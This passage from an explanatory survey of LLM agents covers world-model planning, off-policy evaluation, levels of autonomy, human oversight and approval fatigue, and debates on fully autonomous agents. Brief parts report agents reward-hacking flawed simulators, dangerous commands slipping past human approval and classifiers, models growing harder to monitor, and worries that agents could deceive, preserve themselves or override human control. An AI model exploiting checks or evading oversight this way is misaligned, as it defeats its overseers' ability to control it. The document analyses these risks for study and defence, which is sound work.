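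With 20 rounds of search, the LLaMA-33B model solved every puzzle that needed two moves, 88 per cent of those that needed four and 42 per cent of those that needed six. With step-by-step prompting, the same model solved 17, 2 and 0 per cent respectively. The search relied on ordinary software to list the legal moves and give a higher reward to positions that met more of the goal. In a harder test with Llama-2 70B, success fell from 74 per cent on six-move puzzles to 9 per cent on twelve-move ones.

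*Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to websites. Its system, WebDreamer, used GPT-4o to propose several clicks or searches and describe in a sentence or two how each would change the page. GPT-4o then scored each imagined result as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0). WebDreamer succeeded on 37 per cent of 100 tasks on real websites, compared with 26 per cent for an agent that acted without simulating.

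Gu and colleagues also compared simulation with taking real actions and going back if they failed, which was possible only on test websites that the researchers could reset. Searching with real actions succeeded on 26.2 per cent of tasks, WebDreamer on 23.6 per cent, and the agent that used neither method on 17.6 per cent. Real search took 12 to 16 minutes per task, and WebDreamer took three to four.

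WebDreamer worked best when it simulated one step ahead, and its advantage shrank at two and three steps. After predicting a page, the model tended to predict a useful next click whether or not the real page would offer it, so every option began to look promising.

Agents can choose poorly when their predictions are accurate but don't help them compare actions. Most of a web page stays the same after a click, so a model that reproduces the whole page may obscure the one change that matters. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) trains a model to describe the difference. A second model receives the description and two real pages, one produced by the action and one by an alternative, and picks the page it thinks the action produced. It was right 80.8 per cent of the time with the trained model's descriptions. With a model trained on the same data to reproduce full pages, the figure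 was 47.8 per cent, no better than chance.

The paper then tested the predictions in an agent that used GPT-4o. The agent completed 13.9 per cent of a set of web tasks when it proposed one action at a time, 21.8 per cent when it chose among five, and 28.5 per cent when it also had the predicted results. More than half of the total gain therefore came from considering alternatives. GPT-4o is now an old model, so the differences are more informative than the success rates.

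### Is the prediction what helps?

Testing simulation by removing it also removes the text that describes each option, which might help even if its predictions are wrong. Chen and Chen (2026), in *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*, separated the two effects in ALFWorld, the simulated household. They kept the planner the same and changed only the note attached to each possible action. They tested single choices in 1,590 situations with four options each, calculating the best option exactly, and also ran 134 complete tasks. The figures are percentages for Qwen3.8-27B, an open model.

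| Note attached to each action | Best single choice | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.3 | 81.3 |
| Neutral text of the same length | 85.2 | Not tested |
| The purpose of the action | 86.4 | 86.6 |
| What the agent saw there earlier | 85.3 | 87.3 |
| The model's own simulation | 85.2 | 90.3 |
| Simulations swapped between actions | 78.2 | 76.1 |
| The true result | 93.8 | 88.8 |

The notes clearly influenced the model's choices, because true results improved them and swapped simulations made them worse. But the model's own simulations made no difference to single choices. The most important thing to predict was whether an action would work at all. When the model correctly predicted failure, it would usually have avoided the action anyway. A smaller model, Llama-8B, described 86 per cent of impossible actions as successful. In one case, it was already at a bin but predicted that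 going to the bin would reveal the CD it needed, which raised the score of that useless move above the score of picking up the CD.

In complete tasks, the simulations helped Qwen about as much as the true results did, although two thirds of the objects it predicted weren't there. Chen and Chen attribute this to useful information getting lost in the context during a long run, which a simulation repeats next to the relevant action. A note that only repeated earlier observations produced two thirds of the gain. This would be an easy improvement for the travel agent, whose harness could show the hotel's cancellation terms beside the "book" option without predicting anything.

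The benefit also depends on what simulation is compared with. With another model, Gemma-4-31B, simulation raised the success rate to 76.9 per cent, from 70.9 per cent when the model ranked the options without notes. But the success rate was 77.6 per cent when the model acted on its first choice, so the full procedure brought no overall improvement.

These results are consistent with the gains from a separately trained world model, which can supply information that the agent lacks. When Chen and Chen gave Llama-8B simulations written by the stronger Qwen model, its single choices improved by 5 percentage points. Another option is to predict only whether a proposed action is valid. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system called WALL-E that does this and has the language model plan again if the action is invalid.

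Developers can also train the agent itself to predict. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the Qwen Team (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model to predict the environment's next response, without letting it use any tools. When the model then worked as an agent, its success rate on command-line tasks rose from 33.3 to 39.6 per cent. The explicit predictions in its reasoning were right 78.3 per cent of the time, up from 69.9. In one task, the trained model predicted that a mail server would reject an unknown address without consulting its delivery settings, so it fixed the address list. The untrained model kept changing the delivery settings until time ran out. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from learning to predict rather than from additional training of any kind.

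### Agents trained inside a world model

Developers can also use a world model to train an agent before deploying it. The agent practises in simulation through reinforcement learning, and can then act quickly without simulating each choice.

The Dreamer agents learn this way. Their world model compresses each video frame into a short list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts how those numbers will change after an action. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) tested an early version on finding diamonds in Minecraft, which takes an experienced player about 20 minutes. Dreamer was the first algorithm to learn this from scratch without human examples or a designed sequence of lessons. While learning, it took up to 100 million steps in the real game.

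*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes Dreamer 4, an agent that learned a world model from recorded Minecraft play and practised only inside that model. It was the first agent to find diamonds after learning purely from recordings, and it substantially outperformed an earlier OpenAI agent while using a hundredth of the data. It also did better than agents that only imitated the recordings, which suggests that practising inside the model helped. The world model has two billion parameters and uses 192 frames at a time, or just under ten seconds of play at 20 frames a second.

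Google DeepMind's Genie series generates many different worlds instead of learning one game. Genie 3, announced in August 2025, turns a written description into a scene that a person or an agent can move through at 24 frames a second. DeepMind placed SIMA, an agent that follows instructions in video games, in such scenes and gave it goals. The scenes stay consistent for only a few minutes, so an agent can use them to practise short tasks, such as walking to a door, but not long ones, such as arranging a journey over several days.

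### Simulated people

An agent that writes to a hotel or negotiates a price also needs to predict how people will respond. In *Generative Agents* (2023), Joon Sung Park and colleagues had a language model play 25 residents of a small simulated town. The software saved each resident's experiences as text, retrieved those that were recent, important and relevant, and periodically had the model draw conclusions from them. The researchers gave one resident the idea of holding a Valentine's Day party. Two simulated days later, 13 of the 25 knew about it, and 5 of the 12 residents she had invited came.

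The researchers asked human judges how believable the residents were, which doesn't show whether real people would behave that way. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park and colleagues compared simulations with the individuals they represented. They interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each, put each transcript into a language model's context, and had the model answer a standard social survey as that person. The model's answers matched the person's own 69 per cent of the time. People who repeated the survey two weeks later matched their own earlier answers 81 per cent of the time, so the paper reports the ratio of the two, 85 per cent. For simulations given only basic facts such as age and sex, the ratio was 71 per cent.

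Later results were less encouraging. *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (2025), by Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues, reported 19 studies comparing real people with their simulated counterparts. Across 164 measured outcomes, the correlation between people's answers and their simulations' answers averaged only about 0.2, and the simulations varied less than the people did. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because a simulation can match many survey answers by giving the common reply. The correlation measures whether it captures how one person differs from another.

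For an agent, differences between individual users often matter most. A simulated user might accept a non-refundable fare because most travellers would, even though the real user would refuse it. Asking the user takes one message and gives a more reliable answer.

### Generated environments for training

The Qwen Team also used its world model to replace the software an agent normally practises on. It trained the model on more than 10 million recorded interactions in seven settings, including command lines, phones, websites and search engines. Given a starting state and an agent's action, the model generates the response the real system would produce.

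The largest version's simulated responses averaged 58.7 on a scale of 0 to 100 for how closely they matched real ones, slightly ahead of GPT-5.4 at 58.3. Search engines were the hardest to simulate, with a top score of 37.8, because their results depend on facts that the model may not know and that keep changing.

Agents still improved by practising in these environments. The Qwen Team generated 4,000 office and computing tasks for OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent platform. Practising on them raised a smaller model's score on one test from 47.9 to 55.0. When a general language model without the special training supplied the environment's responses, the score barely changed, at 47.8.

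The instructions given to the simulator also affected the results. On tasks involving several online services, ordinary simulation lowered one test score from 32.4 to 31.5. The score rose to 36.1 when the researchers specified the hidden state of each service and told the simulator to introduce problems, such as temporary errors and incomplete results.

For search, the team avoided the problem of false facts by inventing 1,000 worlds, each with a database of 300 to 500 rows. One world contained a 2029 smartphone ranking with real brands but invented models. An agent can't answer questions about such a world from memory, so it has to search, and it is less likely to mistake the inventions for real facts.

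The team compared this practice with training on a live search engine. On a test that requires agents to fill in tables from the real web, agents trained in invented worlds reached 50.3 within the first 60 training steps, compared with 45.6 for those trained on live search. The simulator was designed to leave full answers out of its search summaries, so agents learned to open the pages. By the end, they opened an average of 4 pages per task, up from 2.5, while agents trained on live search opened 1.5. The advantage therefore came from making practice usefully harder than reality, not from imitating it accurately. The comparison covers only early training.

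### Testing an agent without running it

Developers often have records of an old agent and want to use them to estimate how a new one would perform, because running the new agent costs money and may have irreversible effects. Such estimation is called off-policy evaluation, where "policy" means an agent's way of choosing actions.

The classic method gives more weight to recorded runs that the new agent would be more likely to produce. The weight of a run is

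∏ π_new(aₜ | hₜ) / π_old(aₜ | hₜ)

where π is the probability that an agent chooses action aₜ after history hₜ, and ∏ means that the ratios for all steps are multiplied together. If the new agent is twice as likely to choose each of 30 recorded actions, the run gets a weight of 2³⁰, or about a billion, and overwhelms the others.

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, simulate new runs instead. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it in stages until a plausible result remains. Here the result is a compressed version of the environment's next response, which the model produces as a whole and not token by token. The new agent receives the response and chooses an action, and the world model generates the next response. A separate component predicts the reward at each step. The estimate of the agent's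 performance is

Ĵ = (1/M) Σₘ Σₜ r̂ₜ⁽ᵐ⁾

which is the total predicted reward averaged over M simulated runs.

The generated response depends on the history, the action just taken, and the actions the new agent would probably take afterwards. Using these later actions is unusual, because a real shop returns the same page whichever agent clicked, and it might make an agent look better than it is. But without them, the method ranked agents much less accurately on WebShop, the simulated shop.

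Liu and colleagues compared the estimates with real results in six set-ups. The average rank correlation was 0.82, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The best of five older methods averaged 0.48. Most set-ups contained only five versions of one agent, made by replacing between none and all of its choices with random actions. In one of these, the 95 per cent interval for the correlation ran from −0.91 to 1. Telling a good agent from the same agent making random errors is probably easier than choosing between two good agents, which developers usually need to do. The comparison also tested only whether the agents were ranked in the right order, not whether their predicted scores were correct.

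### Why simulated futures go wrong

Small errors add up over many steps. If each simulated step has a 95 per cent chance of being right, and errors are independent, the chance that ten steps are all right is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

For 20 steps it is about 0.36. Real errors are often not independent, because a wrong prediction becomes the starting point for the next one. But many errors are harmless. If the world model gets the colour of the confirmation page wrong, the agent will still choose the right ticket. Planning again after every real action also prevents old errors from building up.

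A planner makes the remaining errors more harmful by choosing the option with the highest score. Suppose the twelve combinations of train and hotel are equally good, and the simulator misestimates each one's value by a random amount, typically about 20 euros. On average, the highest-scoring combination will then appear about 33 euros better than it is. The errors average out to zero over all the options, but the agent picks the option whose value was overestimated most. This overestimate tends to grow as the agent considers more options.

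Training inside a simulator has the same weakness. In *World Models* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained agents to dodge fireballs in a learned simulation of a video game. Some agents found ways of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing. Agents trained in the least random version of the simulation survived for an average of 2,086 time steps there, but only 193 in the real game. Adding randomness made the simulation's flaws harder to exploit, and average survival fell to 918 steps in the simulation but rose to 1,092 in the real game.

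This is a form of reward hacking in which the planner exploits the simulator's mistakes. A planner can reduce the problem by simulating each option several times, using more than one world model, or marking down options whose predictions disagree. These methods don't catch errors that all the predictions share.

### Agents that can choose to simulate

Even an accurate simulator doesn't guarantee better decisions. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let nine models choose at each step between acting for real and testing an action in an exact copy of their environment. The tasks included crossing a frozen lake, navigating rooms, moving objects with a robot arm and solving box-pushing puzzles. The table shows, in per cent, average success rates and the share of tasks in which the model used the copy at least once.

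| Model | Without the copy | With the copy | Used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 47 | 48 | 21 |
| GPT-5-mini | 41 | 43 | 61 |
| GPT-4o | 40 | 36 | 18 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 35 | 27 | 99.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37 | 33 | 22 |

Only the two GPT-5 models improved on average, and only slightly. The others misread simulated results or kept planning without making progress. Instructing the models to simulate before every action lowered success further. Runs with more simulation also failed more often, although difficult tasks may have prompted the extra simulation.

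Part of the decline may come from the study's design. In the published procedure, each simulated step counts toward the run's step limit, so a model that often simulates has fewer real moves left. Qian and colleagues also tested only models from 2025 or earlier, and didn't include Claude or Gemini. GPT-5 gained 12 percentage points on the frozen lake, where one wrong step ends the task, so stronger models may be learning when simulation is worthwhile.

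Qian and colleagues suggest that agents should simulate several possibilities instead of only their favourite. They also propose training agents to decide when to simulate, with a penalty for doing it too often. In this section's algorithm, ordinary code simulates every option, so the agent doesn't have to decide, but this takes more computation.

### When to try the action for real

Trying an action gives a more accurate result than predicting its outcome, so an agent should usually try actions that are cheap, quick and easy to undo. For example, it has little reason to predict what a timetable search will return when the search takes a second. Programming agents can often run their code in an isolated copy of the system and restore the copy afterwards. In the tests on resettable websites, searching with real actions succeeded more often than simulation, although it took much longer.

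The case for simulation is strongest for irreversible actions, because the agent can't try them and go back. Gu and colleagues give the example of placing an order on Amazon. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) adds that calls to databases and other services can change hidden parts of the environment that the agent can't observe directly. A model that predicts such changes lets the agent compare calls before making one.

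That doesn't make the predictions more reliable for irreversible actions. They may be less reliable, because the training data can include a real example of such an action only if somebody has taken it. The agent should therefore use simulation to work out what could go wrong, then check the facts without committing to anything. Before buying the non-refundable ticket, it can read the fare conditions, place a free hold on the seat if the railway offers one, and ask the user how likely the plans are to change, so that it doesn't have to guess the probability on which the choice depends.

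## How much autonomy agents are given, and what oversight remains

Developers determine part of an agent's autonomy when they design its harness, and users determine the rest when they set its permissions.

### Grading autonomy

Scales of autonomy are older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. The levels of driving automation are a later example.

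The OECD's working paper distinguishes four levels of autonomy, according to PPC Land. The table shows how each applies when the railway cancels the outbound train and a replacement costs 180 euros.

| OECD level | Who decides | What happens after the cancellation |
|---|---|---|
| No-action autonomy | The system recommends, and only the person can act | The agent lists three other trains and the user books one |
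| Low-action autonomy | The system acts only if a person approves | The agent fills in the booking form and waits for the user's approval |
| Medium-action autonomy | The system acts unless a person stops it | The agent announces that it will book in ten minutes, and does so if nobody objects |
| High-action autonomy | The system acts without human involvement | The agent books, and the user finds the new times in the calendar |

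The low and medium levels differ most when the user is asleep. The low-action agent waits and may lose the seat, while the medium-action agent may buy a ticket the user doesn't want. One agent can also have different levels for different actions. If it searches freely but needs approval to pay, it has high-action autonomy for searches and low-action autonomy for payments, and a single grade for the whole agent would hide the fact that payments need approval.

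*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* grades an agent's autonomy by the user's role. Its running example is an agent that helps research and write a report.

- Level 1, operator: the user plans and directs the work. The agent may suggest a search or summarise a page, but it does nothing without the user's say-so.
- Level 2, collaborator: the user and the agent divide the work between them, and the user can take over the agent's part at any time.
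- Level 3, consultant: the agent leads and asks the user for preferences and expertise. The user can pause it and request changes, but may have no way to take over directly.
- Level 4, approver: the agent involves the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants to do something consequential.
- Level 5, observer: the agent makes every decision. The user can read its activity logs and press an emergency off switch.

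The paper illustrates the difference between levels 3 and 4 with a decision about the finished report's format. A level 3 agent asks what the user needs from the report, while a level 4 agent chooses bullet points and asks for a yes or no. The yes-or-no question takes less effort to answer but is also easier to answer without thinking.

The two scales don't match exactly. A level 5 observer can still switch the agent off, so the agent might have only medium-action autonomy by the OECD's wording. The labels can also mislead. On a scale in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), "AI as a consultant" helps only when a person invokes it, but in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* the user is the consultant and the agent leads.

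Whether autonomy is a scale at all is disputed, but *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes that an independent body certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. Testers would first let the agent attempt a set of tasks alone, then with human approval, then with human advice, and so on until it reached a chosen success rate. The least help it needed to reach that rate would determine its level.

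This test fits poorly with the paper's claim that autonomy is a design choice, separate from ability. A badly built agent that never consults anyone would fail the first round and could receive a low grade, even though it would act unsupervised in real use.

A lower level of autonomy doesn't guarantee lower risk either. The paper compares an agent that can earn money on its own with one that first needs a simple approval from its user. Their risks are similar because the approval is so easy to get.

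### What each form of oversight asks of people

To approve an action, a person has to be available, understand the proposal and know enough about what the agent has done so far to judge it. For example, "Pay 210 euros to this hotel" can look fine if the price is right, even when the agent has entered another hotel's number. Approval also takes time, and the last seat on a train may be sold before the person responds.

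With permissions and budgets, the user decides before the run which sites the agent may use and how much it may spend, and the harness enforces those limits on every call without anyone watching. The user therefore has to anticipate how a rule could fail. For example, requiring approval for payments above 100 euros doesn't stop an agent from making five payments of 90 euros, but a limit on total spending can. Neither rule ensures that the agent books the right hotel.

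Programming agents are often confined to a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps their actions from affecting anything outside it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring.

A person who oversees an agent by watching and interrupting it needs to stay attentive throughout the run and have enough time to react. They can stop an agent that has spent ten minutes researching the wrong city, but not a payment that takes one second. Stopping an agent can also leave a task half done, with a train booked and no hotel. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists as an open question what should happen after someone uses the off switch. Developers now often have a second language model monitor the first, but *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026),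 written for the UK AI Security Institute, reports that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

Someone who reviews a run afterwards can take as long as necessary and compare the whole run with the request. This can reveal problems that no single action shows, such as two rooms booked for the same night on different sites. The reviewer needs the harness's record of calls and results, not just the agent's account.

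Whether an agent's action can be undone depends mostly on the environment. A hotel may allow free cancellation until the day before arrival, but nobody can recall an email that the recipient has read. Users can therefore reverse an action only if they review it before the deadline for undoing it. If a user checks the agent's bookings only on Sundays, a 24-hour cancellation period that began on Wednesday will already have expired.

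### Why approval weakens as actions multiply

Park and colleagues examined records of real use and found that runs averaged more than 80 steps. If a user had to approve 84 steps, spending 15 seconds on each would take 21 minutes, spread across interruptions that leave little chance to do anything else. Spending two seconds on each would take under three minutes. Since nearly all the steps are harmless, approving them quickly almost always turns out well, which encourages the habit. Anthropic calls the result approval fatigue.

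By August 2026, users were approving 97 per cent of the permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of those prompts probably concerned safe, routine commands, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. The software vendor Hyrax reports that when Anthropic tested people with dangerous commands, they blocked only 143 of 1,053, or 13.6 per cent. They blocked about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier, which sorts commands into safe and dangerous, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent, and did equally well late in a session.

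The chance of stopping a dangerous action by approval is the product of two probabilities:

P(stopped) = P(the harness asks) × P(the person refuses when asked)

Asking about every action raises the first probability to 1 but lowers the second. With the figures from the test, the chance late in a session is 1 × 0.05, or 5 per cent. Suppose instead that the harness asks only about actions that look consequential, and that these include 80 per cent of the dangerous ones. If the person stays as alert as at the start of a session, the chance is 0.80 × 0.17, or about 14 per cent.

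The 80 per cent figure is invented, and 14 per cent is still poor. Even early in a session, the testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands, so fatigue is only part of the problem. Many commands are presumably hard to judge from their text alone.

People seem to pay more attention to larger questions. Hyrax reports that users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code proposed and 3 per cent of single prompts. Users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because it is dangerous, but the difference suggests that they do read plans. An AI travel agent would similarly use its user's attention better by asking one question about refundable fares than by requesting approval for a dozen searches.

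Anthropic responded by letting the classifier review actions in place of the user. This "auto mode" became the default on several subscription plans in August 2026, but stayed optional for enterprise customers and for developers who use Anthropic's models in their own software. The classifier still let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. A full comparison with human review would also need to count the harmless commands that each blocked.

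Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, reports that auto mode users on its team and enterprise plans ship about 25 per cent more pull requests (packages of code changes submitted for review). But more productive programmers may be more likely to turn auto mode on.

### How people supervise agents in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examines how people supervise agents in real use. It draws on data from Claude Code and from Anthropic's public API, the interface other companies' software uses to call its models.

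For Claude Code, the study measures the length of a turn, from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. It then fell somewhat, while the number of users doubled.

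The rise was steady and didn't jump when new models appeared. Anthropic suggests that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements all contributed, and concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic acknowledges that this figure, called a time horizon, isn't directly comparable with the length of a turn, because it measures human working time. It is also based on a success rate of 50 per cent, so it is weak evidence that an agent can be left alone with important work.

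Users gave the agent more freedom as they gained experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without manual approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, and those with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users.

Anthropic interprets this as users shifting from approving each step to watching and intervening. That is plausible, because someone who approves every step seldom needs to interrupt. But experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more correction. The figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have differed from other users from the start.

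The interruption rate doesn't show how many mistakes people caught, either. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent of cases). In 17 per cent of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 per cent the user already had enough help.

The agent also limited its own autonomy by asking questions. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches. Anthropic warns that the agent may have asked some unnecessary questions and may not have stopped at the right moments.

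The study examined 998,481 tool calls on the public API. About 80 per cent came from agents that appeared to have some safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73 per cent appeared to involve a person in some way. In the sample, 0.8 per cent of the actions, or about 8,000 calls, appeared irreversible. Human involvement was less common on the most complex tasks (67 per cent of calls) than on the simplest (87 per cent).

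These figures have several weaknesses:

- A Claude model did the classifying. In manual checks it sometimes found human involvement where there was none, so the true shares are probably lower.
- The researchers saw each API call separately. They couldn't tell whether a series of harmless-looking calls did harm together, or whether a customer reviewed the work later.
- Some of the riskiest calls were probably security tests and not real use.
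- Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where people can test the results before releasing them. An agent that handles medical records or payments may need closer supervision.
- All the data come from one company's models.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. People made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do, but only 20 per cent of those about how to do it. Claude took about ten actions per prompt on average, and sometimes more than 100.

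Users who knew the subject well delegated more. A typical prompt led to about 12 actions in sessions that the classifier rated expert, and about five in those it rated novice. Expert sessions also succeeded more often, but this may be because experts give clearer instructions, not because they check the agent's actions more carefully.

The June study counts actions instead of minutes, so it doesn't update the February figures on turn length. It also leaves out runs with no user in the conversation, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity. The February turn lengths also come from interactive sessions, so both studies miss much of the most autonomous use. The auto-approval figures have probably been out of date since August, because many users no longer have to choose automatic review.

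### What developers disclose

Users can oversee an agent only through the controls its developer provides. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. It covers fewer systems than the first edition, but in more detail.

Staufer and colleagues use the five user roles to grade the agents. Chat assistants usually operate at levels 1 to 3, and browser agents at levels 4 and 5. Business platforms help an employee design a workflow at level 1 or 2. Once the workflow is in use, an incoming email or a database change can start a run at levels 3 to 5 with no one present.

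One product can also cover several levels of autonomy. ChatGPT Agent uses the same chat window to answer questions and to take actions on websites. Staufer and colleagues warn that users may not expect a request to have consequences outside the conversation. ChatGPT Agent asks for approval before sensitive steps such as a checkout. Comet, a browser agent from the search company Perplexity, runs by itself once started, and users can't easily step in before it finishes.

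| What the index looked for | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A documented way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| Autonomous operation without a documented way to stop it | 4 |
| A detailed record of actions with visible reasoning | 10 |
| No published results from internal safety tests | 25 |
| No information on testing by outsiders | 23 |
| A safety report on the agent itself, not just its model | 4 |

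Some business platforms let a customer stop all agents at once but offer no way to stop just one. A company that wants to halt a faulty invoicing agent might therefore have to halt its customer service agent too.

The University of Cambridge's announcement of the index, *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, reports that 13 agents have "frontier levels" of autonomy. Only four of those had any published safety evaluation of the agent itself.

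Agents may have safeguards that aren't documented, though an undocumented stop button may be of little use to someone who needs it quickly. Staufer and colleagues relied on public information and didn't test the agents, and only four developers sent substantive comments when invited to correct their entries. Many of the products have changed since 2025.

Developers disclose even less about the agents they use internally. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that AI companies report how well they oversee these agents. Anthropic published a first set of its own figures and said it planned to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems.

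### Should anyone build fully autonomous agents?

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue that developers should not build agents at the highest level. The paper comes from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Its scale measures how much of a program's course the model controls:

1. The model's output has no effect on what the program does next.
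2. The model chooses between paths that a programmer wrote.
3. The model chooses a tool and the values to give it.
4. The model decides which steps to take and when to stop.
5. The model writes new code and runs it.

Mitchell and colleagues define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and execute its own code beyond predefined constraints. They start their argument from the unreliability of language models, which give false or inconsistent answers at every level of autonomy. At the lower levels, such an error might lead the model to choose the wrong tool. When an agent takes many steps, one error can cause others, and a fully autonomous agent has no fixed limit to contain the damage. An agent that is free to run any code could also override human control.

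Mitchell and colleagues add that one failure can lead to further harm. An attacker who hijacks an agent and obtains confidential information can use that information to damage the user's reputation or finances and to find more victims. They accept that autonomy also has benefits, since a more autonomous assistant needs less guidance. But they conclude that semi-autonomous systems, over which people keep some control, offer a better balance of benefits and risks.

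The scope of a ban would depend on how "beyond predefined constraints" is interpreted. Claude Code and agents built on CodeAct already write and run programs, but inside a sandbox with no internet connection, such an agent may be able to do very little harm. An AI travel agent with fixed tools and an unlimited payment card is one level lower on the scale, yet it could empty a bank account. A ban would therefore have to specify which constraints an agent must not escape, because the ability to write code would be a poor measure of risk by itself.

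More autonomy could still be worthwhile if its benefits rise faster than its risks. To reach their conclusion, Mitchell and colleagues also have to claim that losing control would be bad enough to outweigh the benefits. This claim is easier to defend for an agent with access to a hospital's systems than for one that arranges meetings.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* says the risks of level 5 agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases, but describes two possible exceptions. One is an agent in a closed environment, such as a simulation, where its actions can't affect the outside world. The other is an agent doing work so complex that the user would introduce errors by intervening. The second exception is harder to accept, because a user who can't follow the work also can't tell when the agent has gone wrong. Someone would need another way to check the result, such as a computer-checked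 proof.

Anthropic argues against regulations that would make people approve every action, saying this would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It would prefer rules based on whether people can monitor an agent effectively and intervene. The company would benefit from looser rules, but the test with dangerous commands supports its objection to requiring approval for every action. The test doesn't show that approval is useless for a few irreversible actions, such as large payments.

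Mitchell and colleagues don't ask for approval of every step, so this objection doesn't refute their main argument. But it weakens the assumption that a person in the loop provides control. A user who approves nearly every prompt without reading it can stop the agent but seldom does. The case for semi-autonomous agents therefore depends on controls that work when people are inattentive, such as spending limits and restricted access.

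### AI that answers but doesn't act

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a more radical alternative, an AI system that isn't an agent. They are concerned that current training methods could produce highly capable agents that deceive people or try to preserve themselves. Their proposed "Scientist AI" would explain the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories to account for the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Both would express uncertainty, so that the system wouldn't present guesses as facts.

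For the conference trip, such a system could estimate the chance that the user's plans will change and explain what the estimate is based on. The user would then choose and buy the ticket. Bengio and colleagues propose more ambitious uses, especially helping scientists with research, including work on AI safety.

They also suggest using the system as a guardrail for agents that other people build. It would estimate the probability that a proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if that probability was too high. Setting the threshold would be difficult. If the guardrail allowed 1,000 actions, each with an independent 0.1 per cent chance of causing harm, the chance of at least one harmful result would be

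1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

so an agent that takes many actions would need a much stricter limit on each one.

Critics can reply that much of an agent's usefulness comes from acting. An agent can rebook a train while the user is asleep, while a system that only answers questions can at best estimate the risk of cancellation. Companies that want the work done may choose the agent even if the other system is safer. This is a strong objection to relying on non-agentic AI for everything, but a weaker one where the answer is the valuable part. A scientist who learns which of 10,000 compounds is most likely to work can run the experiment without giving an agent control of the laboratory.

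Another reply is that someone could easily turn a non-agentic model into an agent. A harness could prompt it for the available action most likely to get the user to Brussels for under 400 euros, carry out that action, add the result to the context and prompt it again. The model would still only respond to prompts, but the system would pursue a goal. Osmond and Jego's argument that agency comes from the loop and its permissions applies here too.

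This reply doesn't defeat the whole proposal. Bengio and colleagues worry partly about unintended goals that a model acquires in training. If their method worked, the only goal in the Brussels loop would be the one in the harness's question, where people could read and change it. But the method wouldn't stop someone from asking for something harmful or stating a reasonable goal badly. The developer would also have to control who could connect the model to tools, and would lose that control by publishing the model's parameters.

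## How errors accumulate over long runs

An agent that rarely makes a mistake on any one step can still fail most of its long runs. Suppose that each step succeeds with probability p, that the steps are independent, and that a single failure ruins the run. A run of n steps then succeeds with probability

P(success) = pⁿ

If each step has a 99 per cent chance of success, independent of the others, a run of six steps succeeds 94 per cent of the time, but a run of 100 steps succeeds only 37 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). To complete 100 steps nine times out of ten, the agent would need a success rate of about 99.9 per cent per step.

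By the same formula, an agent is equally likely to succeed or fail on a run of ln 0.5 / ln p steps. This is 69 steps if it fails on 1 per cent of steps, and 138 if it fails on 0.5 per cent. Halving the error rate therefore roughly doubles this length, so an improvement that is barely noticeable on short tasks can make a large difference on long ones.

### Recovery and repeated mistakes

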